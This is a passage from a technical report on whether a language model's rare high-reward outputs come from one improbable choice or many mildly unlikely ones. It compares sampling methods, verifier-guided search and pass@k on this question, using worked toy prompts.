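# Whether high-reward outputs of a language model form separate modes or rare tails

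## What counts as a separate mode and what counts as a rare tail

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one according to those probabilities, and repeats this on the longer text until it draws a token that ends the output. The same prompt therefore gives different outputs on different runs, and good outputs can be very scarce on a hard prompt.

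A good output is a *separate mode* if reaching it takes one very unlikely choice, and a *rare tail* if it takes many mildly unlikely ones. Suppose a model produces a correct proof for a mathematics problem about once in a million runs. The proof is a separate mode if nearly every run opens with an induction that cannot work, but the rare run that opens with the right substitution then finishes easily. It is a rare tail if the proof depends on twenty smaller points that the model gets right about half the time each, and all twenty must be right in the same run. Repeating the prompt until a correct proof appears takes equally long in both cases. The distinction matters for methods that reuse partly finished outputs, because a run with ten of the twenty points right is worth continuing, while a run that opened with the wrong method has made no progress to keep.

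### The base model, the reward and the tilted distribution

The *base model* is whichever fixed language model does the writing. It may already have gone through post-training, the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Write p(x) for the probability that it produces the output x = (x₁, …, x_T). Because the tokens come one at a time, this is a product, with the prompt fixed throughout:

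p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

A reward r(x) scores the finished output x and may come from a proof checker, software tests, or a second model trained on human judgements. The *high-reward region* A contains every output whose reward reaches a stated threshold, and the *hit probability* q is the chance that one ordinary sample falls in A. If q = 10⁻⁶, the first hit takes a million samples on average, and a batch of a million misses A about 37% of the time. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the same construction for harmful outputs, with a score that rises with the harm.

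Many sampling methods aim at a reweighted version of p, the *tilted distribution*:

p_λ(x) = p(x) exp(λ r(x)) / Z

Here λ sets the strength of the tilt and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Oh, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment*, a paper on image generators, give the usual reason for this form: it maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for straying from the base model. (The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, with weight 1/λ.)

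If the reward is 1 inside A and 0 outside, the tilted distribution gives A a share of q e^λ / (q e^λ + 1 − q), where q is A's probability before tilting and λ is the strength of the tilt. For q = 10⁻⁶, the share reaches one half at λ ≈ 13.8. This share depends only on q and λ, so a separate mode and a rare tail with the same q get the same share. Any difference between them must be in how a sampler reaches A.

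### Neighbours, moves and barriers

People's heights can have two modes with a dip between them because heights have an order, with 170 cm between 160 and 180. Oh and colleagues can rely on something similar because their image generators start from a vector of random noise, which can shift slightly in any direction. Strings of text have no such arrangement. "The limit is zero" and "The limit is infinite" differ by one token but contradict each other, while two proofs of the same theorem may share almost no tokens. Until we define which strings are neighbours, the only mode of a distribution over strings is its most probable string, and we can't meaningfully ask whether one region is separate from another.

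Choosing which outputs count as neighbours means choosing a *move set*, the changes a sampler can make to an output in one step. For example, to get from a correct proof by induction to a correct proof by contradiction, a sampler that can only replace one token at a time has to pass through hundreds of hybrids of the two. The base model gives these hybrids almost no probability, so they form a *barrier*, a set of improbable outputs that a sampler with a given move set must cross to pass between two regions.

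A different move, *suffix resampling*, keeps the output up to some cut and has the model write the rest again. One such move can replace the induction with the contradiction without passing through a hybrid, provided the cut falls before the choice of method and the model then chooses the other one. This may still be rare. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) shows that if the choice sits at position t* in a text of length ℓ, a cut placed uniformly at random revisits it with probability t*/ℓ, which is one move in a hundred for a choice at the tenth of a thousand tokens. Switching methods is hard here because the right move is rare, even though no improbable outputs lie in between. The paper describes this as low conductance, where conductance measures how easily a random process leaves the region it is in.

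Low conductance lengthens the *mixing time*, the number of steps a Markov chain (a process whose next state depends only on its current one) needs before its state is close to a sample from its target distribution. Zhou and colleagues took their sampler from *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), in which Karan and Du warn that a bad starting point or a bad way of proposing changes can make the mixing time exponentially long. A chain that mixes quickly and one that mixes slowly may have the same target distribution.

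A third move set discards the whole output and starts again. Every region is then one step from every other, but a region with q = 10⁻⁶ still takes about a million tries to reach. Rarity and separation are therefore different difficulties. Oh and colleagues also distinguish them. In their layout task, the prompt fixes boxes in which objects must appear. Good starting noise is rare, and a chain of small moves can also get stuck on an image that matches two boxes out of four, because the images between it and a better arrangement score worse.

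### How the chance of success rises along an output

Left-to-right generation gives one natural way to arrange the possible outputs, as a tree. The root is the empty output, each branch adds a token, and each leaf is a finished text. The *prefix value* V of a partial output, or prefix, is the probability that the base model, continuing from there, produces an output in A. V equals q at the root, 1 at leaves in A, and 0 at leaves outside A.

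At each step before the output ends, the average of V over the possible next tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities, equals the current V. A token that multiplies V by m can therefore have a probability of at most 1/m, because a more likely token would by itself push the average above the current V. For example, a token that raises V from one in a million to one half multiplies it by 500,000, so its probability is at most two in a million.

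For a prompt with q = 10⁻⁶, V rises by a factor of a million between the root and the leaf of every successful output. In a separate mode, one branch supplies most of that factor, measured in powers of ten, and success is likely from then on. In a rare tail, the factor builds up over many branches, each supplying only a small part. The measure has to be in powers of ten because absolute differences would make an even climb look like a sudden jump at the end. If V doubles twenty times to reach 1, for example, the last doubling accounts for half of the absolute rise.

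Three invented prompts show how different routes arrive at nearly the same q. In each, a wrong choice ruins the output.

| Case | Route to a good output | q | Largest single rise in V | Its share of the total, in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate mode | One branch with probability 2 × 10⁻⁶, then success half of the time | 1.00 × 10⁻⁶ | 500,000-fold | 95% |
| Rare tail | Twenty choices, each right with probability 1/2 | 0.95 × 10⁻⁶ | 2-fold | 5% |
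| Mixed | One branch with probability 1/1,000, then ten choices at 1/2 | 0.98 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,000-fold | 50% |

The mixed case is probably not unusual, and no sharp line separates it from the others. A set A can also be mixed because some good outputs come through a single branch and others by a long climb. Strictly, then, the label applies to a single successful output, but it can be extended to a prompt when most of the probability inside A lies on outputs of one kind.

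There is some evidence on how V behaves in real models, though for easier prompts. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), Microsoft's account of a language model, follows GPT-4o through one solution to a competition mathematics problem, using 529 fresh completions from each token to estimate the chance of success. The chance starts at 0.31, changes sharply at a few "pivotal" tokens, and changes little elsewhere. One pivotal token, the word "negative", made a doubtful solution likely to succeed, and it was not a rare choice, since the model had given it a probability of 0.31. Many far less probable tokens in the same solution had no such effect. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) similarly reports that a token's probability has only a slight positive correlation with whether the text changes course there.

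These findings only partly carry over to rare successes. When V starts at 0.31, it can rise by a factor of at most 3.2, so a common token can account for most of the rise, but by the rule above this is impossible when V starts at one in a million. The other half of the finding should still hold, since an unlikely token may just be an odd synonym that leaves V unchanged. A low probability is therefore necessary for a large jump in V but far from sufficient, and listing a text's most surprising tokens would be a poor way to find the decisive ones.

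The definition is limited because it assumes moves that extend or regenerate text from left to right. Suppose a program needs a minus sign in its second line, and the model nearly always writes a plus and never goes back to correct it. V drops to almost zero at the plus, and the working programs form a separate mode for suffix resampling, but a sampler that edits single tokens may reach a working program in one step.

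A rare tail can be hard to sample too. If a prompt asks for a secret six-digit code and all digits are equally likely, V rises tenfold with each correct digit, so the correct code is a rare tail with six steps. But every wrong code gets zero reward, so nobody without the code can tell whether the first few digits are right. A sampler can exploit a gradual rise in V only if there is some visible sign of it. Liu and colleagues use the term *reaction coordinate*, borrowed from physical simulation, for a score on partial outputs that is meant to provide that sign. The example also shows that the definition leaves room for judgment, because six adjacent digits could reasonably count as one choice, which would make the correct code a separate mode.

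### The height of a peak and the mass of a region

A good answer in a separate mode need not be an especially probable string, although the word "mode" suggests a peak. Suppose a prompt has about 10¹² ordinary outputs with a probability of 10⁻¹² each, and one further output with a probability of 10⁻⁵. That output is the peak of the distribution, ten million times as probable as any other. It still appears only about once in a hundred thousand samples, because the ordinary outputs, though each is very improbable, together have almost all the probability.

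*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) illustrates the same effect with twenty flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The most probable sequence is all heads, at 0.08%. Any particular sequence with fourteen heads is about 160 times less probable, but there are 38,760 of them, and sequences with thirteen to fifteen heads account for over 53% of the total probability. Nearly all samples come from a large collection of individually improbable outcomes, which information theorists call the typical set. Natural language has many such outcomes, sentences that *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) describes as "individually rare but collectively frequent".

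The empty output is the best-documented case in text. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, studied translation systems for which earlier work had found that the most probable translation of a sentence is often empty. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence. On held-out sentences from the training data, the empty translation appeared at least once for 7.2% to 29.1% of sentences, depending on the language pair, and an average of 1.2 times for those sentences. The distinct translations among the 1,000 samples covered an average of 16.4% to 57.8% of the total probability, but less than 1% for languages with less training data when the text came from a different domain.

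These systems were small by present standards, but the effect is not limited to them. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) gives the example of a short story about a girl and her telescope, where the most probable continuation is again to stop immediately, with a probability of about 1 in 2,400. "Sarah never looked back." is nearly as probable, at about 1 in 2,900. The most probable continuation in this example is useless to a reader, and its higher probability is not a sign of quality.

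The reverse case, mass without a peak, matters more for rare good answers. A correct proof can be worded in an enormous number of ways. If 10¹⁴ of these wordings had a probability of 10⁻²⁰ each, A would have a mass of 10⁻⁶ but no significant peak. A could still be a separate mode if all those wordings started with the same unlikely opening.

Which of the two quantities matters depends on the sampler's target distribution. Ordinary sampling and the tilted distribution with a 0-or-1 reward depend only on the mass of A. The *power distribution* instead raises the probability of each whole output to a power α above 1 and renormalises, which magnifies peaks regardless of how good the outputs are. With α = 2, the lone output in the example of 10¹² strings gets a weight of 10⁻¹⁰, against a combined 10⁻¹² for all the others, so it goes from one sample in a hundred thousand to about 99 in a hundred.

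### What the literature calls a mode

Published work uses "mode" in several senses, and claims about modes in one sense do not carry over to another. Eikema and Aziz mean the single most probable string. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word for both the most probable string and the most probable next token. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) uses a similar sense when it calls a sampler "mode-seeking" because it drifts towards more probable sequences. For Zhou and colleagues, modes are lines of reasoning, such as the two proof methods above. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) describes a histogram of reward scores for one prompt as "bimodal". Two peaks in a histogram need not correspond to two regions of text, since outputs with equal scores can differ in every other respect.

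The term "tail" is used even more loosely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies it to any rare harmful output, however the model reaches it, as do Liu and colleagues. That usage counts a separate mode as part of the tail, whereas this section uses "tail" in a narrower sense that excludes separate modes.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), a study of how training shifts probability between good and bad solutions, uses "mode" in the sense closest to this report's, as a group of outputs. It assumes a map φ that assigns every finished output to one of a small number of "reasoning modes", such as standard solution paths. The probability of a mode is the sum of p(x) over all outputs x that φ assigns to it. This *coarse-graining* ignores differences in wording but keeps differences in approach. The single-string picture is the limiting case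 in which φ assigns each distinct string to its own mode.

Rad and colleagues say their results hold for any reasonable φ, but whether an output counts as rare depends more on which φ is chosen. If φ groups outputs by final answer, a lucky guess falls in the same mode as a sound derivation, and a rare method that reaches a common answer doesn't count as rare. If φ separates every wording, every output counts as rare.

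Arithmetic puzzles allow a cleaner grouping. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, work with Countdown, a game in which the player must combine given numbers to hit a target, using each number once. They group solutions into families by the first number and the first operation. To make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, the family that opens with "4 ×" contains both 4 × 7 − (9 − 5) and 4 × 9 − (5 + 7). The chance of a solution through a given family is then a product of two factors:

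P(solve through the family) = P(enter the family) × P(finish correctly, having entered)

Zhou and Li call the factors access and execution. A family is a separate mode when access is tiny and execution is large, as in the first row of the table, where they are 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 1/2. If access is ordinary and execution is tiny, the split is less conclusive, because the low execution could come from many small hurdles or from another improbable branch deeper in the tree.

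For Countdown, a program can list every solution in advance. For most prompts nobody can, so researchers group sampled outputs instead. Zhou and Li object that these clusters cannot include a branch that the model never samples. The objection fully applies to rare answers. A family of answers with a probability of 10⁻⁶ is absent from a thousand samples 99.9% of the time, so its absence from the clusters is almost no evidence that it does not exist.

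## Three artificial prompts with the same chance of success

Suppose three prompts each call for an output made of twenty choices, and an output is good only if all twenty are right. The base model succeeds on each prompt with probability q = 2⁻²⁰, or one in 1,048,576.

On the *graded* prompt, the model gets each choice right with probability 1/2, independently of the others, and the score is the number of right choices so far. On the *branch* prompt, the first choice is right with probability 2⁻²⁰, and if it is right, the other nineteen always are too. The score is the number of right choices so far if the first was right, and zero otherwise. On the *end-scored* prompt, the model has the same probabilities as on the graded prompt, but the score is 1 for a finished output with no mistakes and 0 for everything else.

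The branch prompt is a separate mode, since V jumps from 2⁻²⁰ to 1 at the first choice. The other two are rare tails in which V doubles with each right choice, and they differ only in whether the score reflects this progress.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N draws N independent outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. For each of the three prompts, finding a good output takes 1.05 million samples on average. If q is the chance that a single sample is good, all N samples fail with probability (1 − q)^N, which is close to e^(−qN). A 95% chance of success therefore takes N ≈ 3.0/q, or 3.1 million samples.

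In a batch of 1,000 samples for the graded prompt, the best output most often has 17 right choices. For the branch and end-scored prompts, about 999 of every 1,000 such batches contain only zeros. The scores can therefore show when reward rises gradually, but a batch of zeros could come from either of the other two prompts.

### Metropolis–Hastings

Metropolis–Hastings starts from one output and keeps changing it. At each step it proposes a new output y in place of the current output x, and either moves to y or stays. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, give the standard rule, which accepts y with probability

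min(1, π(y) g(y → x) / (π(x) g(x → y)))

Here π is the target distribution, which only has to be known up to a constant factor, and g is the probability of proposing one output from the other. If π is the tilted distribution and the proposal redraws part of the output from the base model, the base model's probabilities cancel for these prompts, and the acceptance probability is min(1, exp(λ(r(y) − r(x)))). The sampler accepts every proposal that raises the reward, and accepts one that lowers it by one point with probability e^(−λ).

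Suppose each proposal for the graded prompt picks one of the twenty choices at random and redraws it. With k choices wrong, a proposal corrects one of them with probability k/40, so the next correction takes 40/k proposals on average. A typical output starts with ten wrong choices. If λ is so large that the sampler rejects every proposal that would make a correct choice wrong, it needs an average of 40 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10) ≈ 117 proposals to get all twenty right. At λ = 3.3, where the tilted distribution puts about half its probability on A, the sampler occasionally accepts such a proposal, which raises the average to about 145.

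Unlike in the artificial prompts, the choices in real text depend on one another. Changing a single word therefore often lowers the text's probability, which makes the acceptance rule more likely to reject the edit.

Suffix resampling can avoid such barriers, but it can get stuck on the graded prompt. Suppose an output's first choice is wrong and its other nineteen are right. Only a cut before the first choice can repair it, and a sampler that picks cuts uniformly makes that cut in one proposal out of twenty. The model then redraws all twenty choices, and at large λ the sampler accepts the result only if at least nineteen are right. Of the 2²⁰ equally likely results, 20 meet this condition and differ from the old output. The chain therefore leaves the old output with probability (1/20) × (20/2²⁰) = 2⁻²⁰ per proposal, which is also the probability that one plain sample is perfect.

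The table gives the average number of proposals for both move sets, at large λ.

| Move | Graded prompt | Branch prompt | End-scored prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw one choice | About 120 | More than 21 million | About 2.2 million |
| Redraw everything after a random cut | About 1 million just to leave the output above | About 21 million | About 1.1 million |

This sampler does worse than best-of-N on the branch prompt because only one proposal in twenty revisits the first choice. On the end-scored prompt, the current and proposed outputs both score zero until the first success, so the sampler accepts every proposal and moves among ordinary outputs. Suffix resampling saves some generation by rewriting only about half the output each time, but the sampler must still score about a million outputs.

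### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo builds many partial outputs, called *particles*, side by side. In the basic version that Zhu and Lu analyse, the base model extends every particle by one step. The sampler gives each particle a weight V̂(new prefix) / V̂(old prefix), where V̂ is an estimate of how promising a prefix is. It then draws a new population from the old one in proportion to the weights, which copies promising particles and drops poor ones.

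On the graded prompt, a wrong choice can be detected from the score immediately, so the weight can be 1 for a particle with no wrong choices and 0 for any other. About 500 of the 1,000 particles survive each choice, and copies of them replace the rest. Every particle that survives the twentieth choice is in A.

The product of the twenty survival fractions also estimates q. When N independent draws are used to estimate a probability P, the relative variance of the estimate is (1 − P)/(NP). *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) gives this formula for plain sampling. With P = 1/2 and N = 1,000, the relative variance is 0.001 per choice. Over twenty choices it adds up to about 0.02, a relative error of about 14%. The whole run generates as much text as 1,000 ordinary outputs, while plain sampling needs about 52 million outputs for the same precision.

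On the branch prompt, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 particles makes the right first choice is only 0.00095, so in nearly every run all the particles fail and the estimate of q is zero. In the rare run that finds the branch, usually only one particle takes it, which gives an estimate of 1/1,000, about a thousand times too high. Adding particles improves the chance of finding the branch only in proportion to their number, as in best-of-N.

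A high-reward region can also contain both kinds of output. Suppose half of A's probability came through a gradual climb and half through an isolated branch. A run with 1,000 particles would almost always find the climb and miss the branch, so its estimate would be about half the true q. Repeated runs would give similar estimates, which would make them look more accurate than they are. Cérou and Guyader mention a similar danger in importance sampling, another method for rare events. It can do worse than plain sampling when the event has two or more most likely ways of happening.

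On the end-scored prompt, all weights are equal until the last choice, so 1,000 particles work no better than 1,000 ordinary samples. Only an estimate of V from some other source can help. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses almost the same case. Its model writes D random bits, and the only good output is D zeros. Sampling whole outputs until one is good takes D × 2^D calls to the model on average. With a perfect *process verifier*, which reports whether a prefix can still lead to a good output, a sampler can redraw each bit until the verifier accepts it. This takes 2D calls on average. For D = 20, the first method averages about 21 million calls and the second averages 40.

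Botta and colleagues also show that a better sampler cannot always replace the verifier. In their construction, the model writes every bit but the last at random, and the last bit always breaks the required parity unless the earlier bits match a secret string. A sampler gets no information about the secret string until it tries that exact string, so the work required grows as 2^D.

Estimating V by running the base model from a prefix and counting successes takes too many completions on the end-scored prompt. Even after a right first choice, V is still only 2⁻¹⁹, so the first success takes about half a million completions on average. A useful V̂ must come from a source that needs less compute, such as a model that has learned from other prompts to recognise progress.

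A perfect verifier helps less on the branch prompt. The sampler can stop after a wrong first choice, but it still has to draw a first choice about a million times before it gets the right one. Botta and colleagues point out that one can instead submit every possible next token to the verifier. If the first choice is one token from a vocabulary of 100,000, this finds the branch in at most 100,000 checks, no matter how improbable the token is. But a verifier with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would also accept about a hundred wrong tokens.

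### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting can climb a score that appears only on finished outputs. Cérou and Guyader trace the idea to work in the 1950s on particle transmission and polymer shapes. It sets a series of rising score levels and writes the rare probability as a product:

P(score ≥ L_n) = P(score ≥ L₀) × P(score ≥ L₁ | score ≥ L₀) × … × P(score ≥ L_n | score ≥ L_(n−1))

In each round, the sampler discards the outputs that score below the next level and replaces them with copies of the others. It then changes the copies with Metropolis–Hastings moves that cannot take their scores below that level. The adaptive version chooses each level from the current scores, for example so that three quarters of the outputs survive. Cérou and Guyader prove that, with a large population, the adaptive version is as precise as using optimally placed fixed levels.

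If the graded prompt's count of right choices appeared only at the end, sequential Monte Carlo would have no partial counts to guide it. Splitting would still work, since an output with 14 right choices can be the starting point for one with 15. With 1,000 outputs and a level at each score from 10 to 20, the relative error would be about 22% if the moves made all copies independent. The last level contributes the largest share of the variance, a little over 40%, because only one in 21 outputs with at least 19 right choices is perfect. Redrawing single choices would mix the copies well enough. Suffix resampling would leave many of them stuck on an early mistake, as it does in an ordinary Metropolis–Hastings run.

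On the branch and end-scored prompts, splitting has no levels to use between failure and success, so in almost every run all 1,000 outputs in the first round score zero. Cérou and Guyader's proof assumes that the score varies continuously, which excludes such cases. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) proves that the adaptive estimate is unbiased when resampling is exact, meaning that its average over many runs equals the true probability. A single run can still be far off. The 1,000 particles on the branch prompt also give an unbiased estimate, but it is zero in 999 runs out of 1,000.

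### Parallel tempering

Parallel tempering runs several Metropolis–Hastings chains with different tilt strengths, from λ = 0 (the base model) up to the λ of interest. Occasionally it proposes swapping the current outputs of two chains. If the chains have tilts λ₁ and λ₂ and outputs x₁ and x₂, it accepts the swap with probability min(1, exp((λ₁ − λ₂)(r(x₂) − r(x₁)))). High-reward outputs therefore tend to move to the strongly tilted chains, while the weakly tilted chains keep exploring.

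This can make suffix resampling work on the graded prompt. At λ = 3.3, once the other nineteen choices have settled, a chain with a wrong first choice takes about 50,000 proposals on average to correct it. At λ = 1 it takes about 180, because the chain is more likely to accept losing several right choices on the way. A chain at λ = 1 would be a poor sampler by itself, since its target puts only 0.2% of its probability on A, but it can find outputs with a right first choice and pass them to a chain at higher λ.

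On the branch prompt, tempering cannot find the isolated region faster than the base model does with the same compute. Until some chain finds it, every score is zero, so every chain accepts every proposal and the tilt has no effect. Swaps only exchange one zero-score output for another. Each proposal still comes from the base model and contains the right first choice with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, whatever the chain's λ. Ten chains therefore search at most ten times as fast as one, using ten times the compute. The same is true for the power distribution if the chains run from α = 1 upwards. Tempering can still help once a chain has found the region, because a strongly tilted chain will keep the good output while the others continue searching.

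A chain that samples from a flatter distribution than the base model's could help find the rare option. Raising the sampling temperature to 2 takes the square root of each probability and renormalises. If the first choice has only two options, this raises the rare one's probability from one in a million to about one in a thousand. The effect is weaker with a real vocabulary because the useless tokens also become more likely. If 50,000 tokens, including the right one, each had a probability of 2⁻²⁰ and one common token had the rest, temperature 2 would raise the right token's probability only to about 1 in 51,000.

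### Reasoning as a walk between clusters

On the branch prompt, a single step is either certain to succeed or almost certain to fail. *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies a more complex version, with a few hard steps among many easy ones. It treats a chain of thought as a Markov chain whose states are whole assertions, such as a sentence or an equation. Easy steps, such as rearranging an equation, connect assertions within a cluster. Hard steps, such as applying the right theorem, lead from one cluster to another and have a small probability of order ε. The process is *metastable*, meaning it stays in one cluster for a long time before it jumps to another.

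The theory assumes K clusters of about M states each, and makes four further assumptions:

- Within a cluster, the chain mixes quickly and visits all states about equally often.
- Each cluster has a few hard steps leading out of it, and at most one to any given other cluster.
- Getting from the problem to the solution takes on the order of K hard steps on average.
- From any cluster, the chain can get to every other cluster without too much difficulty.

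Under these assumptions, the average time to reach the solution is of order KM/ε, up to logarithmic factors. The chain is at a state with an exit roughly 1/M of the time and, when there, takes the exit with probability of order ε, so each escape takes about M/ε steps. Reaching the solution takes on the order of K escapes. With ten clusters of 100 states and ε = 10⁻⁶, this is around a billion steps.

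Kim and colleagues then add a search for the hard steps. It starts several walks in a random cluster, runs them long enough to map the cluster, and then records the step by which each walk leaves. After enough rounds, the search has found every hard step with high probability. Making those steps more likely, up to a ceiling ε_max of order 1/(M (log M)⁴), cuts the average solution time to KM/ε_max.

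The search takes about KM/ε steps, as many as solving one problem without it. It therefore doesn't speed up a first discovery, which is consistent with the branch prompt. The theorem's saving applies only to later problems, which can go through the same hard steps at the higher probability.

Kim and colleagues also show why boosting all unlikely steps is not enough. A cluster can contain unlikely steps that don't lead out of it, and from nearby these look the same as exits. They add a task whose answer depends on which steps along a path were hard. To do this task, a gradient-based learner with access only to the neighbourhood of the path needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with K. Telling the two kinds of step apart requires exploring whole clusters.

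The model assumes that clusters exist, so it cannot be used to test whether real chains of thought have them. It also lets the walk continue indefinitely and return from a wrong cluster, whereas on the branch prompt a wrong first choice is final. With a limit of T steps, the chance of escaping even one cluster is roughly Tε/M when that number is small. If a solution needs several escapes, V rises in a few large jumps, so the solution is neither a purely separate mode nor a smooth tail.

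### Errors in the estimate of V

With an exact V, the sampler would solve the end-scored prompt in twenty choices. It would choose each token in proportion to p(token | prefix) × V(prefix + token), which gives every wrong choice a weight of zero. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method samples exactly from the target distribution. The computation it needs depends on the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any single token. That factor is 2 on the graded and end-scored prompts but 2²⁰ on the branch prompt, although the target raises the probability of a whole good output by a factor of 2²⁰ on all three.

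In practice, V̂ is a trained model with errors. Rohatgi and colleagues give two examples of how small errors can add up. In the first, the base model writes the letters a, b and c at random, and an output is good if it has no c. V̂ is exact, except that it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest letter is an a. With ε = 0.1, the sampler picks a about 52.4% of the time instead of the correct 50%. This shifts the expected number of a's by about one standard deviation over 400 letters, and by nearly five over 10,000. But every output still avoids c, so this error would not matter to someone who needs just one good output.

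In the second example, V̂ gives each prefix the value of the prefix before it. V̂ is then the same for every possible next token, so it can't help choose between them, even though it is never wrong by more than a factor of two.

With the same delay, a left-to-right sampler on the end-scored prompt would make every choice without guidance. The signal that its last choice was wrong would arrive one step later, too late to change it. Even if an exact score guided the final choice, the first nineteen would still all have to be right by luck, which takes about half a million restarts.

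Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called VGB, which can delete tokens as well as add them. From the current prefix, it either adds a token, with weight p(token | prefix) × V̂(prefix + token), or deletes the last token, with weight V̂(prefix), choosing in proportion to these weights. (Half the time it stays where it is, which guarantees convergence.) With the delayed V̂, a wrong choice on the end-scored prompt gives every further token a weight of zero, so VGB has to backtrack. Not counting the pauses, it takes about 780 moves on average to find the good output. Backtracking makes the search slower when V̂ is perfect, since VGB still takes about 400 moves, while the sampler that never backtracks takes twenty.

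The general guarantee requires V̂ to be within a factor 1 + ε_V of the true value at every prefix, and the reward of finished outputs to be exact. For outputs of H tokens, the walk then comes close to its long-run distribution in about H²(1 + ε_V)⁴ steps, up to logarithmic factors. In that distribution, finished outputs have exactly the right relative probabilities, regardless of V̂'s errors at earlier prefixes. Because the walk may stop at an unfinished output, getting a finished one takes about H³ steps in total, which a refinement reduces to H². Under a weaker condition, which limits V̂'s errors only on average over outputs from the target distribution, Rohatgi and colleagues prove only that most outputs typical of the target keep a reasonable probability.

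The branch prompt remains difficult despite these results. Backtracking lets the sampler reconsider the first choice, but it still has to find the right token, either by sampling it or by checking the whole vocabulary. The condition on V̂ is also hard to meet there. If a model's training included no successes from the right opening, there is no obvious reason it would assign that opening a value near 1.

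Sequential Monte Carlo is similarly sensitive to errors. Zhu and Lu measure how far V̂ at a prefix differs from the average of V̂ one step later. The two would be equal for the true V. If they always agree within a factor of 1 + ε, the number of particles that Zhu and Lu prove sufficient for T steps grows as L⁶T(1 + ε)^(6(T−1)), where L is the largest factor by which V̂ can change in one step. For T = 1,000, the last factor is about 400 at ε = 0.001 but about 10²⁶ at ε = 0.01. Some growth of this kind is unavoidable, since they also prove that any sampler needs on the order of (1 + ε)^(2T/3) steps in the worst case. Their upper bound excludes values of exactly zero, so it does not strictly cover the three prompts. But a jump like the one on the branch prompt would make L at least 2²⁰, and the L⁶ factor would make the bound too large to be useful.

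More particles may not correct a biased V̂ in practice. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) applies backtracking to continuous outputs and varies only the verifier's error. It reports that backtracking recovered the target about equally well at every error level, though larger errors made it slower. With a finite number of particles, sequential Monte Carlo kept giving the modes the wrong weights when the error was large. Relying more on the verifier also magnifies its errors. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) shows that when the target raises the verifier's score to a power, doubling that power doubles the possible error in the logarithm of an output's weight.

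Rohatgi and colleagues show that keeping only the prefixes with the highest V, as beam search does, can fail even when V is exact. V averages over future outputs, so it can favour a region where every reward is small over one where a few rewards are large. In their example, scaled here to twenty random bits, an output that starts with 1 always earns a reward of about 0.002. An output that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last ten bits are all 0, and nothing otherwise. V is about 0.002 after a 1 and 0.001 after a 0, so a sampler that always takes the prefix with the higher V starts with 1 and never earns more than about 0.002. Sampling in proportion to V earns a reward of 1 a third of the time.

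Rohatgi and colleagues' experiments use small models and mostly test whether VGB reproduces the target distribution. When Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better than the sampler without backtracking. The two samplers did about equally well on the types of object in the test cases and on the number of distinct test cases. For the most part, VGB needed more computation to achieve its benefits.

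Another of their tasks resembles the graded prompt. The same model has to write 32 tokens of English without the letter "e", and any violation is visible as soon as it occurs. If each token avoided the letter with probability 0.65, independently of the others, about one output in a million would succeed. Simply blocking every token that contains an "e" enforces the rule, but the sampler may start a sentence that has no natural ending without the letter. VGB used a very crude V̂ that was zero after any "e" and otherwise assumed the same risk of a violation at every remaining position. Over a broad range of values for that risk, GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences as more coherent than those from simple blocking, and a larger Qwen model assigned them higher probabilities.

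## Repeated sampling of mathematics and code problems

The simplest way to measure the rarity of good answers is to draw many independent outputs for the same prompt and count the correct ones. Researchers have done this for hundreds of mathematics and programming problems, sometimes with 10,000 samples per problem. The counts give good estimates of q, but they cannot show whether the correct outputs form a separate mode or a rare tail.

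### Pass@k for one prompt

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k independent samples is correct. As with best-of-N, all k samples fail with probability (1 − q)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k

This formula depends on the outputs only through the success probability q. The graded, branch and end-scored prompts of the previous section have the same q, so their pass@k is the same for every k, including 9% at 100,000 samples and 61% at a million. Even a full list of which samples succeeded wouldn't distinguish the three prompts, because each sample succeeds independently with probability q in all three cases. Distinguishing them requires other information, such as the text of the outputs or scores on unfinished ones.

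In practice q is unknown, and putting the observed success rate into the formula gives estimates that are too low on average. For example, if q is 0.001 and an evaluator draws 1,000 samples, the true pass@1,000 is 63%, but this method gives 47% on average. The usual estimator avoids the bias. With c correct outputs among n samples, it computes the chance that a random choice of k of those n samples includes a correct one:

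1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The estimator only works for k up to n.

### Ten thousand attempts per problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, applied this estimator to five benchmarks. Two contain mathematics word problems (grade-school GSM8K and the harder MATH), one formal proofs, and two programming tasks. They drew 10,000 samples per problem on four of the benchmarks and 250 on SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt is a long session of editing a real code repository.

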